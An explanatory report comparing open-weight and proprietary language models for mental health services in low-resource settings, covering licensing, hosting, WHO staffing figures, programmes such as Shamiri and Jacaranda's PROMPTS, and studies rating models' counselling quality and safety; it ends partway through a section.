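# Open-weight and proprietary language models in low-resource mental health services: the case for and against deployment

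## What are open-weight and proprietary models, and what is a low-resource mental health service?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes replies to what a user types or says. Mental health services with few specialists and little money are considering such models for counselling patients, supporting lay counsellors and screening, and they can choose between two kinds. The company that builds a proprietary model does not release it, so others use it through that company's service or a partner's. Other people can download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

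Discussions of open-weight and proprietary models tend to conflate who owns the model, where it runs and how large it is. These properties can occur in almost any combination. For example, an open-weight model can run on a third party's server on another continent, and a proprietary model can be small.

### Weights, licences and the word "open"

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (providers also charge by the token). Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The calculation uses numbers called parameters, or weights, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. A finished model consists almost entirely of its weights, so anyone who has the file containing them and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic can run the model without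 the developer's help or knowledge.

An open-weight model's licence sets out what people may do with it. A permissive licence lets anyone run the model, alter it, build a product on it and pass on the altered copy. A restrictive one limits some of this, for example by ruling out certain uses or kinds of user. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what models can do, labels open-weight releases in its database as restricted or unrestricted, and the label can differ between releases from the same company. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese firm Moonshot released in November 2025, is restricted, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, is unrestricted. A clinic therefore has to read the licence of the exact release it means to install. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba all sell proprietary models and have also released open-weight ones, so a company's name doesn't always show which kind a model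 is.

Open-weight is a weaker property than open-source. With ordinary software, open source means that anyone can read the code, change it and rebuild the program. An equivalent language model would come with its training code and training data, or at least a full account of the data, because those produced the weights. Developers rarely release them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none included the account of training data that the definition requires. However, a Swiss public consortium has published a national model's weights, data and training code together.

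A mental health team that has a model's weights can put ten thousand questions to the model and measure the answers. But without the training data, the team can't check whether the training text included any counselling in Hausa, or how much of the material on suicide came from internet forums.

Researchers use terms such as "open-source" loosely. *It's Not Only Attention We Need* (Bucher, Egger and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 papers on language models in mental health care. It calls a model open-source if its architecture and weights are both available, whether or not its data is. Even under this broad definition, 23 of the 40 papers whose models the reviewers could classify used proprietary models, while 13 used open-source ones and 4 used open-weight ones. Many of the open-source models were older programs that sort text and cannot hold a conversation.

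### Size, fine-tuning and quantisation

Parameter counts range from about a hundred million to a trillion or more, and "small" usually means up to about 10 billion. In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on health questions in 15 languages and had to sort the open-weight models into small and large groups to make sense of the results. The small group started at 1.5 billion parameters, while the large group included a 32-billion-parameter model and DeepSeek-R1, which is many times larger. Three medical models, with extra training on health text, formed a third group. An average result for "open-weight models" across such a range is a poor guide to how the one a clinic can afford to run will perform.

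Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, for one purpose. It changes the model's weights, so a service needs either the weights or an owner willing to do the training for it. Fine-tuning is optional. Most of the studies that Bucher and colleagues reviewed adapted their models by prompting, which means writing instructions into the text the model receives, without changing its weights.

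Quantisation means storing each weight at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for a good phone. The rounding reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on the model and the task. Two clinics that say they use the same model may therefore be running versions that behave differently, and a safety test of one version doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

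Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, tested a language model on the kind of computer that a poorly funded hospital might own, with a single ordinary processor and no graphics card. The model had 7 billion parameters and was a version of the open-weight Mistral 7B, fine-tuned for conversation in Korean and other languages. They had it translate psychiatric interview notes and then suggest diagnoses. Each task took about three hours on average, so the setup is better suited to overnight paperwork than to live conversation.

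The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in the first part of the year, while its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber security and about seven for a test of visual reasoning.

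These are general measures of capability, and a model could do well on all of them and still counsel badly. The leading open-weight models also tend to be far too large to run on a clinic's own equipment. Epoch AI published a more useful estimate for clinics in August 2025. It estimated that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, a service with modest hardware in late 2026 can run a model that scores about as well on benchmarks as the best proprietary model of late 2025.

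### Four ways to run a model

A service chooses an arrangement as well as a model, and the table shows who controls what in each arrangement. "Safety settings" covers behaviour trained into the weights, standing instructions sent with every message, and guardrails, which are filters, classifiers or rules around the model that catch dangerous messages or replies.

| Arrangement | Version | Data | Safety settings |
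|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary model through its owner's service | The owner decides what to offer and when to retire it | Messages go to the owner's or a partner's servers, under a contract | The owner sets them; the health service can add its own on top but cannot remove the owner's |
| Open-weight model on someone else's cloud | The hosting company decides what to offer; the health service can take the same weights to another host | Messages go to the hosting company's servers, under a contract | The developer trains in the basic behaviour; the host may add filters; the health service adds the rest |
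| Self-hosting | The health service decides, and nothing changes until it changes it | The health service holds the data, on a server it owns or rents | The health service sets everything beyond the trained-in behaviour, and can alter that too by fine-tuning |
| On-device model | The app's maker decides, but old versions persist on phones that do not update | Messages stay on the phone or laptop unless the app sends them elsewhere | The app's maker sets them before release and has little means of correcting them on a phone that is offline |

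Owners of proprietary models often offer dated versions, which give a service some control over which model it uses. For example, Epoch AI lists one of OpenAI's models under the date 20 November 2024. A service that requests a dated version gets the same model each time until the owner withdraws it, while an undated name may refer to a different model the next month.

People tend to forget the second row, in which another company hosts an open-weight model. Epoch AI lists two Chinese models served this way, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 by Fireworks and GLM-4.7 by Together. Both hosts are American companies that run open-weight models on their own machines and charge for access. To the clinic, this feels just like using a proprietary model, and patients' words still go to a company's servers, so an open-weight model isn't necessarily more private. By contrast, a clinic that self-hosts on a rented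 server rents an empty machine and installs the model on it.

Running its own model gives a service more control but also more work. Kim and colleagues, who favour local models for psychiatry, concede that these need installation, technical skill and sometimes a lot of computing power, while a cloud model needs only a connection. A self-hosted model has a crisis filter only if somebody at the service builds one and keeps it running. On-device models need neither a server nor a connection, which makes them attractive where most people are offline, but nobody at the service sees a conversation that goes wrong.

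### The service: few specialists and very little money

A low-resource setting is a place where specialists, money, connectivity or equipment for care are scarce. Most such places are in low- and middle-income countries. WHO's *Mental Health Atlas 2024* (2025), for which the World Health Organization surveyed health ministries and received answers from 144 countries, gives these medians:

| Country income group | Specialised mental health workers per 100,000 people | Psychiatrists per 100,000 people | Government mental health spending per person, US$ | Share of government health spending |
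|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.6% |
| Lower-middle | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 1.0% |
| Upper-middle | 19.3 | 1.7 | 2.35 | 1.4% |
| High | 67.2 | 7.0 | 65.89 | 4.3% |

A district of 500,000 people with the median staffing and spending of low-income countries would have five or six specialised mental health workers in total, half a psychiatrist, and about $20,000 a year of government money for mental health. At the high-income medians, it would have 336 workers and about $33 million. The spending figures are rough, since only eight low-income countries reported any and ministries struggle to trace mental health spending inside general primary care, but no plausible correction would close the gap. WHO found a median of 0.05 specialised workers for children per 100,000 people in low-income countries, or one for every two million.

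The treatment gap is the difference between the number of people who have a condition and the number who get adequate care for it. WHO's *World mental health today* (2025) cites an estimate that only 9% of people with major depression worldwide received minimally adequate treatment in 2021. Minimally adequate meant a month of medication plus four visits to a doctor, or eight visits for psychotherapy. Coverage was 27% in high-income countries and often below 3% in parts of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. Access to digital tools is also unequal, because only 27% of people in low-income countries were online in 2024, compared with 93% in high-income ones.

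The usual response to a shortage of specialists is task-sharing, in which trained non-specialists deliver psychological care under supervision. A specialist teaches a short, structured treatment to people without a clinical degree in mental health, such as nurses or community health workers, who then deliver it session by session from a manual. They refer anyone who is suicidal, psychotic or not improving, and a supervisor regularly reviews their cases with them and corrects mistakes.

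Training staff appears to be easier than getting treatment to patients. In the WHO survey, 90% of countries reported training primary care workers in mental health, but only 19% offered psychological treatment in more than three-quarters of their primary care centres. The share was 5% among low-income countries and zero among the 36 lower-middle-income countries. A shortage of supervisors is probably one reason. The workforce counts above leave out non-specialised staff, so they understate how many people could deliver a simple treatment, but not how many could supervise it. In the imaginary district, the five or six specialists who could supervise also have to look after everyone with a severe illness.

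Programmes of this kind need a way to tell who is depressed and who is getting better, and many use the PHQ-9, a questionnaire with nine questions. Each asks how often in the past two weeks a symptom of depression, such as low mood or poor sleep, has bothered the person. Answers score from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and a higher total, up to a maximum of 27, means worse symptoms. Services often assess people who score 10 or more, since a high score alone is not a diagnosis. Researchers commonly count a fall of 5 points as a change that matters to the patient. The ninth question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, so a person with a low total can still need urgent help.

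### Four uses, with different risks

Where a language model would fit into such a service makes a great difference to what can go wrong.

Direct counselling carries the most risk because nobody checks the model's replies before the patient reads them. A bad reply reaches the patient within seconds, possibly when they are in severe distress. Socrates 2.0, one of the systems that Bucher and colleagues describe, plays a therapist and leads users through the questioning that cognitive behavioural therapy uses to test a person's beliefs.

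When a model drafts replies or suggests next steps for a lay counsellor, the counsellor decides whether to use them. This protects patients only if the counsellor catches the model's mistakes, and a lay counsellor with a few weeks' training is less likely than a psychologist to notice that a fluent suggestion is wrong. People also stop checking when their caseload is heavy. If a counsellor sends every draft unread, the model is in effect counselling the patient directly.

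In training and supervision, the model interacts only with counsellors. It can play a patient so that a trainee can practise, or comment on the record of a session. Some people in the field think models should do this work and leave the counselling to humans. Mistakes take effect slowly, so a supervisor has time to catch them, but a model that teaches a bad habit may teach it to every counsellor in the programme.

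Screening and record-keeping are harder to classify by risk because the risk depends on how the service uses the output. A session summary that the counsellor reads and corrects is among the safest uses. A screening result that decides who sees a clinician is riskier. Suppose a service screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed, with a model that correctly identifies 90% of people with depression and 90% of people without it. The model would flag 180 people, half of them wrongly, and miss 10 who are depressed. Five or six specialists would then have 90 unnecessary assessments to do, and the 10 depressed people sent home would probably never learn of the mistake.

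Most of the research effort has gone into detection. Bucher and colleagues counted 14 papers on detecting disorders or emotional states, 5 on conducting exercises with patients and 4 on training professionals. Only 4 of the 55 papers measured an effect on the people using the tool, and 2 of those involved diagnosed patients.

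## Would open-weight models bring support to people who now get none?

The main argument for open-weight models in places with little care is about access. It has four steps:

1. There are too few specialists to treat, or even assess, most of the people who need help.
2. A language model can do part of what specialists do.
3. With open weights, a local organisation can build a tool, adapt it and keep it running without the owner's permission, the owner's prices or a connection to the owner's servers.
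4. So more people get support.

Few people dispute the first step. The WHO figures above establish it for groups of countries, and individual countries can be worse off. AfricaNewsAnalysis' *An African-built AI is making mental health support more accessible* (2026) cites a 2021 count of fewer than 300 psychiatrists in Nigeria for more than 190 million people, or roughly one for every 630,000.

The second step supports proprietary models just as well, and only the third is about openness. The fourth doesn't follow from the others, because a tool that works may still not reach people without phones, and it adds little for people who already talk to ChatGPT.

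### Training and supervising lay counsellors

Van Heerden, Pozuelo and Kohrt (2023) gave an early statement of the second step in *Global Mental Health Services and the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. They thought a model trained on manuals and therapy transcripts might one day treat thousands of people at once, but they recommended first using models to help train and supervise lay workers. In their view, supervision is the bottleneck in low-income countries because someone has to score recorded sessions against a checklist. Many programmes can't afford that, so they give lay workers brief training and no supervision, an approach the paper calls "train and hope". They proposed that models play clients for lay workers to practise on, write learning materials, review session transcripts and give feedback, so that specialists have time for the harder supervision.

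Software could extend support to more people by letting each supervisor oversee more lay providers. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* (Lilan, Mochama and colleagues, 2026) describes Shamiri, a Kenyan programme in which young lay providers lead groups of 6 to 15 secondary school students through a four-week course on ideas such as gratitude and personal values. One supervisor oversees about ten providers, who together reach about 100 students at a time if each leads one group. If software let the supervisor oversee twenty providers without a fall in quality, the programme could reach about 100 more students with no extra specialist, and a provider would still lead each group in person.

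*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether practising on simulated patients improves counselling skills, in a randomised study of 94 novices in the United States and Britain. Everyone had a ten-minute text chat with one simulated patient, practised for 20 minutes with a second, then chatted for ten minutes with a third. One group also got written feedback on its replies during the practice. That group improved its use of questions and reflections (repeating back what the patient has expressed) by between 0.3 and 0.4 of a standard deviation from the first chat to the last. The group that only practised became less empathetic, by about half a standard deviation.

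Louie and colleagues suspect that the trainees learned this from the simulated patients, who were sceptical of advice but responded to a cold reply much as they did to a warm one. The trainees therefore gave bad advice less often but had no reason to stay warm. Programmes that give lay workers only a chatbot to practise with may see the same loss of warmth. The study lasted 75 minutes, used software to score the chats and had no group without AI, and none of the trainees went on to counsel a real person.

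The system used OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o to play the patients, because it stayed in character well, and Meta's open-weight Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, to give feedback. Llama 2 was fine-tuned on experts' comments on real counselling transcripts.

Shamiri has tested the supervision part of this idea in Kenya. Its supervisors review only 10–15% of sessions, so Lilan and colleagues built shamiriAI to review recordings for them. A small version of Whisper, a speech recogniser whose weights are public, first turns the recording into text. Other software masks names and places, and then Gemini 2.5 Pro, a proprietary Google model, scores the session from 1 to 7 on six points, such as whether the provider covered the required content. The supervisor gets a written report. The team fine-tuned Whisper on eight hours of Kenyan sessions, in which people switch between English, Swahili and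 Sheng (Nairobi slang that mixes the two). The fine-tuning took about 11 hours on one modest graphics card.

The results were poor. The transcripts had about one error for every three words, though most of the meaning survived. Human supervisors from other sites scored the same 52 sessions, and their scores barely correlated with Gemini's on any of the six points. On required content, Gemini gave an average of 3.2 and the humans 6.1. Lilan and colleagues think Gemini gave credit for the scripted phrases, while the humans also accepted paraphrases.

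They are more hopeful about "purity", the absence of material from outside the manual. Gemini's purity score came within a point of the humans' in 73% of sessions. But every human score fell between 5 and 7, so a program that gave each session a 6 would have come within a point every time. The human raters may be partly at fault, since they agreed with one another only moderately and gave nearly everybody high marks. Shamiri plans to improve the tool and then run a randomised trial to test whether it helps providers and students.

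Few other programmes have got even this far. The *Mental Health and AI Field Guide* (2025), written by Google, Grand Challenges Canada and the McKinsey Health Institute with help from several large lay-counselling programmes, acknowledges that there have been only a few pilots and that many of its ideas are theoretical. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (2026), a review of the research, supports using such tools in addition to human supervision but says it is too early to draw conclusions about whether clients benefit. So models can help to teach basic counselling skills, at least briefly and in English, but nobody has yet shown that a model can supervise lay counsellors well enough for a programme to take on more counsellors.

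### Services that people already use

The best evidence that an open-weight model can serve large numbers of poor people comes from pregnancy care. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, runs a free text-message service called PROMPTS for women who attend public clinics. The service began by sending appointment reminders, and women started replying with questions. In 2019 Jacaranda added a program that sorted the messages by urgency and sent replies that staff had written in advance, according to IDRC, a Canadian funder of the work. In 2024 Jacaranda finished its own language model, UlizaLlama.

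According to Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2025), Jacaranda built UlizaLlama by adapting Meta's open-weight Llama 3 to Swahili and then training it on more than a million health questions and answers. After this training, the model could answer about 70% of incoming questions, typically low-risk ones on topics such as diet and exercise. *Demo: Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports that UlizaMama, the version in service, handled over 12,000 questions a day, with an automatic check on the quality of its replies.

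PROMPTS has kept growing. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports 15,000 questions a day and about 700,000 users a year. Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* reports that the service has reached 3 million mothers in Kenya in total and projects more than 5 million across four countries by 2027. In March 2026, Jacaranda and eHealth Africa (2026) launched it in Hausa and English in Kano, in northern Nigeria, aiming to reach 25,000 mothers.

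This evidence supports the access argument less than the totals suggest. Some of the 3 million mothers used PROMPTS before it had a language model. The service reaches women without internet access because it works by text message, and a proprietary model could answer text messages too. Even with open weights, Jacaranda still relies on big technology companies, since it runs on Amazon's cloud and built UlizaLlama partly with a grant from Google's foundation.

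Because the model's weights were open, the Kenyan organisation Jacaranda could retrain it for its own users and keep the result. It could also give copies to others, which it could not have done with GPT-4o. The Global Health Network, a research-sharing platform, reports that Jacaranda released the retrained model, UlizaLlama, for others to customise and intends partner organisations to use it too.

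Answering questions about pregnancy is also very different from counselling someone with depression. A nurse can check in seconds whether an answer about eating avocados is right, but a message from someone who feels worthless has no single right answer, and the reply depends on what the person has been through and what they wrote last week. PROMPTS shows that the delivery works at scale, but not whether a model could do the counselling.

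African companies have built chatbots for mental health itself. The Nigerian firm FriendnPal, which Esther Eruchie founded in 2023, offers OurPadi, an app in which people can type or talk to a chatbot, track their moods, join forums and reach human therapists. Eruchie told AfricaNewsAnalysis that it focuses on stress and its triggers and does not diagnose. SereniMind, another Nigerian service, dates from 2024 and pairs a chatbot with a directory of therapists for young people (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria's SereniMind Combines AI Chatbot and Therapist Directory*). A Nigerian company can build on a proprietary model as easily as on an open-weight one, so local ownership of an app doesn't show which kind it uses. Unlike PROMPTS, these two apps can't count as evidence for open-weight models unless their makers name one they use.

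The largest mental health programmes still rely on people to provide support. In Zimbabwe, Friendship Bench trains lay counsellors, many of them grandmothers, who talk with clients on benches outside clinics. Since its nationwide expansion began in 2022, it has given 775,680 clients access to support, according to GACD, an alliance of health research funders, which is more people than PROMPTS serves in a year. StrongMinds, which treats depression through group therapy led by laypeople, is growing the same way. It announced in April that it would train community health workers in two Tanzanian cities to lead groups (StrongMinds, 2026). An AI tool that helped such programmes serve a tenth more clients would probably reach more people than most chatbots do.

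### Chatbots that run on the phone

Openness makes the clearest difference for on-device models, because an app that calls a proprietary service stops working without an internet connection. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (Vimaleswar, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) describes EmoSApp, an Android app built for Indian students. It runs the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.2, with about 1.2 billion parameters, on the phone.

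They fine-tuned it on roughly 5,000 emotional support conversations and on 14,582 questions and answers from eight psychology textbooks. ChatGPT wrote the questions and answers from the books, so a proprietary model helped to make the open one. At first, the user waited 46 seconds for the first word on a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory. Quantisation after training made the model faster but less accurate, so the team simulated the rounding during fine-tuning to let the model adjust to it. This cut the file from 2.3 gigabytes to about 1 and the wait to under 6 seconds, after which the text appeared faster than most people read.

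Fifty students then talked to EmoSApp and to Meta's compressed version of the same model, in random order and about the same problem. They rated EmoSApp higher for empathy (4.18 against 3.76 out of 5) and overall (3.84 against 3.58), but slightly lower for the usefulness of its suggestions and for safety. The gains were modest, and the comparison model was weak. The team invited students whether or not they had a mental health problem. Each conversation lasted ten minutes at most, so the ratings reflect first impressions.

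EmoSApp also has faults that would matter in a real service. The crisis helpline numbers it gives are American, a behaviour of the original Llama model that fine-tuning did not remove. A user who knows how can rewrite its standing instructions. Vimaleswar and colleagues intend it only for mild problems and released it for research use, so a clinic can't simply install it for patients.

An offline chatbot doesn't need a connection, but it does need a good phone. EmoSApp needs at least 6 gigabytes of memory. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Menta*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of the open-weight Qwen 3 to look for signs of depression, stress and suicide risk in social media posts. The model takes up only about 3 gigabytes of memory, but they demonstrated it on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, one of the most expensive phones on sale when it came out. Some people have a good phone but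 no affordable data, such as students in places with bad coverage, though the poorest patients usually have neither.

### Objections to the access argument

Free proprietary chatbots already reach many of the people that an open-weight tool would serve. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people in eight countries who used chatbots such as Pi and ChatGPT for their mental health. Many had turned to a chatbot because therapy was too expensive, unavailable or unhelpful. One was a 28-year-old in a less developed part of China. In allAfrica's *Rwanda: AI Can Open Door to Mental Health Care* (2026), the Rwandan clinical psychologist Jean-Pierre Ndagijimana describes young people who consult AI because they fear being seen at a clinic. "They have it in their hands," he said. Nobody has good figures for how common this is in poor countries. Still,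 an open-weight tool should be judged by how many people it reaches who would not otherwise have used a chatbot, and they may be a small share of its users.

Defenders of open-weight tools can argue that the owner of a free chatbot can withdraw it at any time. NewsDay's *Echoes in the machine*, a Zimbabwean polemic against AI therapy, describes a man whose only confidant disappeared when the app "upgraded". A general chatbot also has no link to local care, whereas a nurse at PROMPTS can look up a woman's earlier questions and call her. This benefits users, but it comes from the nurses and the records, so Jacaranda would have the same advantage with a proprietary model.

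A second objection is that the people with the least care are also the least likely to have a phone, data, electricity or enough schooling to type out how they feel. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online. Women are less likely than men to own a phone, and a woman who borrows her husband's may not want to write about him on it. These barriers limit open-weight and proprietary models equally, except that an open-weight model running on the phone can work without a connection. But running a model on the phone can also drain the battery faster, and the user may have to pay to charge it.

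The practical replies depend little on who owns the weights. Text messages work on the cheapest phones and, according to Million Lives Club's *PROMPTS*, don't incur data charges for the user. Voice, which OurPadi offers, helps people who can't read well, though it needs more data over the internet. The most complete reply, which goes back to van Heerden and colleagues, is to give the tool to the counsellor. Students in Shamiri's groups would benefit from software that made their group leader better, without needing a phone, a connection or an account themselves.

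The third objection is that a tool may uncover need that nobody can meet. About 7% of messages to PROMPTS are urgent enough to go straight to a nurse. At current volumes, a team of 18 receives about 1,000 of these a day. Smisha Agarwal, a digital health specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that such services work best where a functioning health system already exists. Mental health services rarely have that support. If a chatbot reached 50,000 people in the district of half a million described earlier, and 7% of them needed a specialist, the five or six specialists there would have 3,500 new people to see.

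Automatic advice to seek help is little use to people who have no help available. Siddals and colleagues interviewed a Czech woman with depression who kept getting advice from the chatbot to speak to a professional, even though she had already tried her local crisis line and got nothing from it.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because it applies to human programmes too. Friendship Bench's counsellors can refer difficult cases to higher-level services, but the World Economic Forum's *This 'Friendship Bench' is improving mental health for Zimbabweans* (2019) reported that those services can't always match the bench's quality, and nobody concluded that the grandmothers who counsel there should stop. Records of unmet need can also help a service argue for funding. Jacaranda already uses anonymous feedback from mothers to show clinics what they are missing, such as breast examinations.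 And many people with mild distress will never need a specialist. Ndagijimana's rule that AI can be the entry to care but shouldn't be the destination is sensible. By that rule, the case for deployment is stronger in countries such as Rwanda, which has put psychologists and mental health nurses in its health centres, than in places with no further care to offer.

### When openness itself adds reach

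A service can probably reach as many people with a proprietary model as with an open-weight one if it has a reliable connection and its patients speak a language that proprietary models handle well. Open-weight models help services reach more people only in narrower circumstances.

Open-weight models can bring support to people who now get none when patients or lay workers have decent phones but no dependable connection. EmoSApp shows that this is technically possible but does not yet show that anyone benefits.

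Open-weight models bring support to people who now get none when proprietary models fail in a language or local way of speaking and their owners have no commercial reason to fix it. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, most of them scarce online, according to the news site Context. Jacaranda faced this situation when it trained Llama 3 in Swahili. The advantage can disappear, however. By 2025 Shamiri's team, also in Kenya and free to choose its model, had compared several and found that Gemini, which is proprietary, handled its mixed-language transcripts best.

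Open-weight models bring support to people who now get none when a programme can't send its material to an outside company and would otherwise have to leave it unused. Shamiri chose Whisper partly to keep recordings of schoolchildren off other companies' servers. A supervision tool can't help anyone if it isn't allowed to receive the recordings, though how far running it locally protects people is a question for later.

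Open weights also help a service keep supporting the patients it already reaches. If the owner of a proprietary model raises its price, leaves the country or retires the version a service depends on, patients may lose their support, whereas a downloaded model keeps working under its original licence. None of the projects above rescued a service in this way, so for now this protection is a precaution.

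Each of these also requires somebody to do the work. Jacaranda had engineers, grants, a large store of real questions and years of experience with its users before it trained a model. A district clinic with two nurses has none of that, so being able to download a model won't help it much. It is more likely to benefit from open weights when an organisation like Jacaranda adapts a model once and lets others use the result.

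## How good are open-weight models at counselling, compared with proprietary ones?

How well open-weight models compare with proprietary ones depends mostly on their size. In tests published in 2026, the best large open-weight models replied to mental health questions about as well as the best proprietary models. Small models that a clinic could run on its own equipment usually score somewhat lower, with a larger gap in practical guidance and handling of risk than in warmth.

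Nearly all the evidence consists of ratings of models' replies to messages, often from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and safety. The raters have been psychiatrists, researchers, paid members of the public and other language models, but not the people who needed the help.

### A small Korean model against GPT-4o

The most careful comparison of small open-weight models with a proprietary one is a South Korean study, *Optimizing Small Local Language Models for Culturally Competent Mental Health Counseling* (Han, So and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with a diary app whose users write about their day and get a counselling reply. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 3.1 and two models that Korean firms had built with Korean in mind, SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 Light and LG's EXAONE 3.5. The training data was 1,558 diary entries, each with a reply drafted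 by an AI and revised by mental health professionals. The team trained the models for 20 passes over this data, instead of the usual one to three, because with less training the models drifted off the subject and made things up.

Ten psychiatrists then read 50 later diary entries. Each entry came with four replies in random order, one from each fine-tuned model and one from GPT-4o, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model wrote each reply. A.X 4.0 Light did best of the small models.

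| Quality, rated 1 to 5 | A.X 4.0 Light | GPT-4o | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportiveness | 3.39 | 3.45 | .26 |
| Cultural appropriateness | 3.30 | 3.29 | .58 |
| Fit to the individual | 3.31 | 3.44 | .03 |
| Safety | 3.11 | 3.33 | <.001 |

The other two small models scored significantly below GPT-4o on all four qualities. One of them was EXAONE, so starting from a model built for Korean was not enough by itself to match GPT-4o.

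The high P values in the first two rows don't show that the small model is as good as GPT-4o. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equal. A high one means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a real one. To show equivalence, researchers decide beforehand on the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the plausible range for the true difference lies within that margin. Han and colleagues set no margin. They acknowledge that their result isn't formal equivalence, although they use the word "equivalence" elsewhere in the paper.

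A rough calculation from the averages and spreads of the ratings puts the true gap in supportiveness between 0.04 points in the small model's favour and 0.16 in GPT-4o's. The calculation treats each model's 500 ratings as independent, which they aren't, so the real range could be wider. There may be a modest gap, but a large one is unlikely.

The set-up also favoured the small models. They had extra training on more than a thousand replies written for this app, and the team used GPT-5 to find the settings that produced each model's best writing. GPT-4o had no extra training and ran on its default settings. The study doesn't show how it would have scored with the same help. It also doesn't show how much the extra training improved the small models, because the psychiatrists didn't rate versions without it.

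Even with these advantages, the small models did worse on safety, where all three averaged about 3.1, roughly 0.2 below GPT-4o. An average can't show whether a model was slightly worse in many replies or much worse in a few, which is what a service has most reason to fear. Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have scored higher because it wrote cautious, generic replies that were less culturally appropriate. Their own figures don't support this, since the best small model and GPT-4o differ by only 0.01 on cultural appropriateness. Their conclusion that such models aren't ready to work without human review is better supported.

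The psychiatrists agreed much less about GPT-4o's cultural appropriateness than about A.X 4.0 Light's (0.21 against 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Han and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o adapts to Korean norms in only some replies. But this measure also falls when all the replies are about equally good, because there are few differences in quality for raters to agree on. The low figure could instead mean that GPT-4o was consistent.

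The psychiatrists rated none of the models highly, and every average in the study fell between 3.0 and 3.5, not far above the middle of the scale. The diary format is also less demanding than live counselling, because the model writes one reply and never has to respond to what the person says next. The 50 entries came from a pool written by only 28 people, 26 of them women.

### What near-perfect ratings can hide

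A Peruvian study found no difference in safety between GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, neither of which was fine-tuned (Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and colleagues, 2026, *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*). Both models got the same instructions to act as a supportive cognitive behavioural therapist and to keep replies short. Four members of the research team played three invented patients, in English and in Spanish, and rated the replies. This produced 816 exchanges, half with each model.

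GPT-4o scored higher for completeness (4.43 against 3.97), clarity (4.67 against 4.48) and coping with vague messages (4.61 against 4.45), but the team estimated that its token charges were more than 100 times as high. The models barely differed in tone or accuracy, and both averaged 4.80 for safety.

Ratings this close to the top show that neither model often wrote something plainly unacceptable to these patients. They don't show that the two are equally safe, because replies that deserve a 5 and replies that are better still get the same score. The result also depends on the raters' criteria. A reply counted as safe if it wasn't stigmatising, didn't make the patient feel guilty, didn't recommend particular drugs, and didn't encourage self-harm or stopping treatment, so a model that responded to a hint of suicidal thoughts with sympathy and then changed the subject could have passed.

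Small tests can also miss rare failures. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues report that none of 408 replies was unsafe enough to earn the lowest score, but by a standard statistical rule the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 140. At that rate, a service the size of Kenya's PROMPTS, which handles 15,000 questions a day, would send about 110 such replies daily.

The same four people wrote the patients' lines and judged the answers. Each exchange had only one rater, so the team couldn't check whether raters agreed. The patients' lines also differed slightly between the two models. In the published examples, the researcher playing Ruby, a depressed teacher, opens with a vague line to GPT-4o and a much fuller account to Llama.

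*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test and found differences that this one could have missed. It put 33 models through 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, most of them involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, and covered 125 combinations of model, instructions and settings. Scores for clinical judgement averaged 99.8 out of 100, so nearly all the models look the same on that measure. But scores for exploring risk, which means asking what is needed to understand how much danger the person is in, averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. GPT-4o played the patients and did the scoring, and its scores matched the consensus of a panel of clinicians on 94% of items.

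### Trainee therapists, forum users and nine models compared

*Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with eight German trainee psychotherapists on behavioural activation, a treatment that helps depressed people resume rewarding activities. Both groups answered 20 multiple-choice questions and responded to ten scenes from therapy. The trainees then attended a five-hour workshop and had five weeks to study before taking the test again. The models were given the course material in their prompts.

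Two psychotherapists rated the written answers without knowing their source. They scored the models higher than the trainees for empathy, both before the course (4.33 against 3.14 out of 5) and after it (4.35 against 3.64). The trainees wrote by hand, so they may have lost marks for brevity. They also had to rely on memory, while the models were given the course material. In a similar comparison, *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated answers from Meta's Llama slightly above those of other therapists on most qualities.

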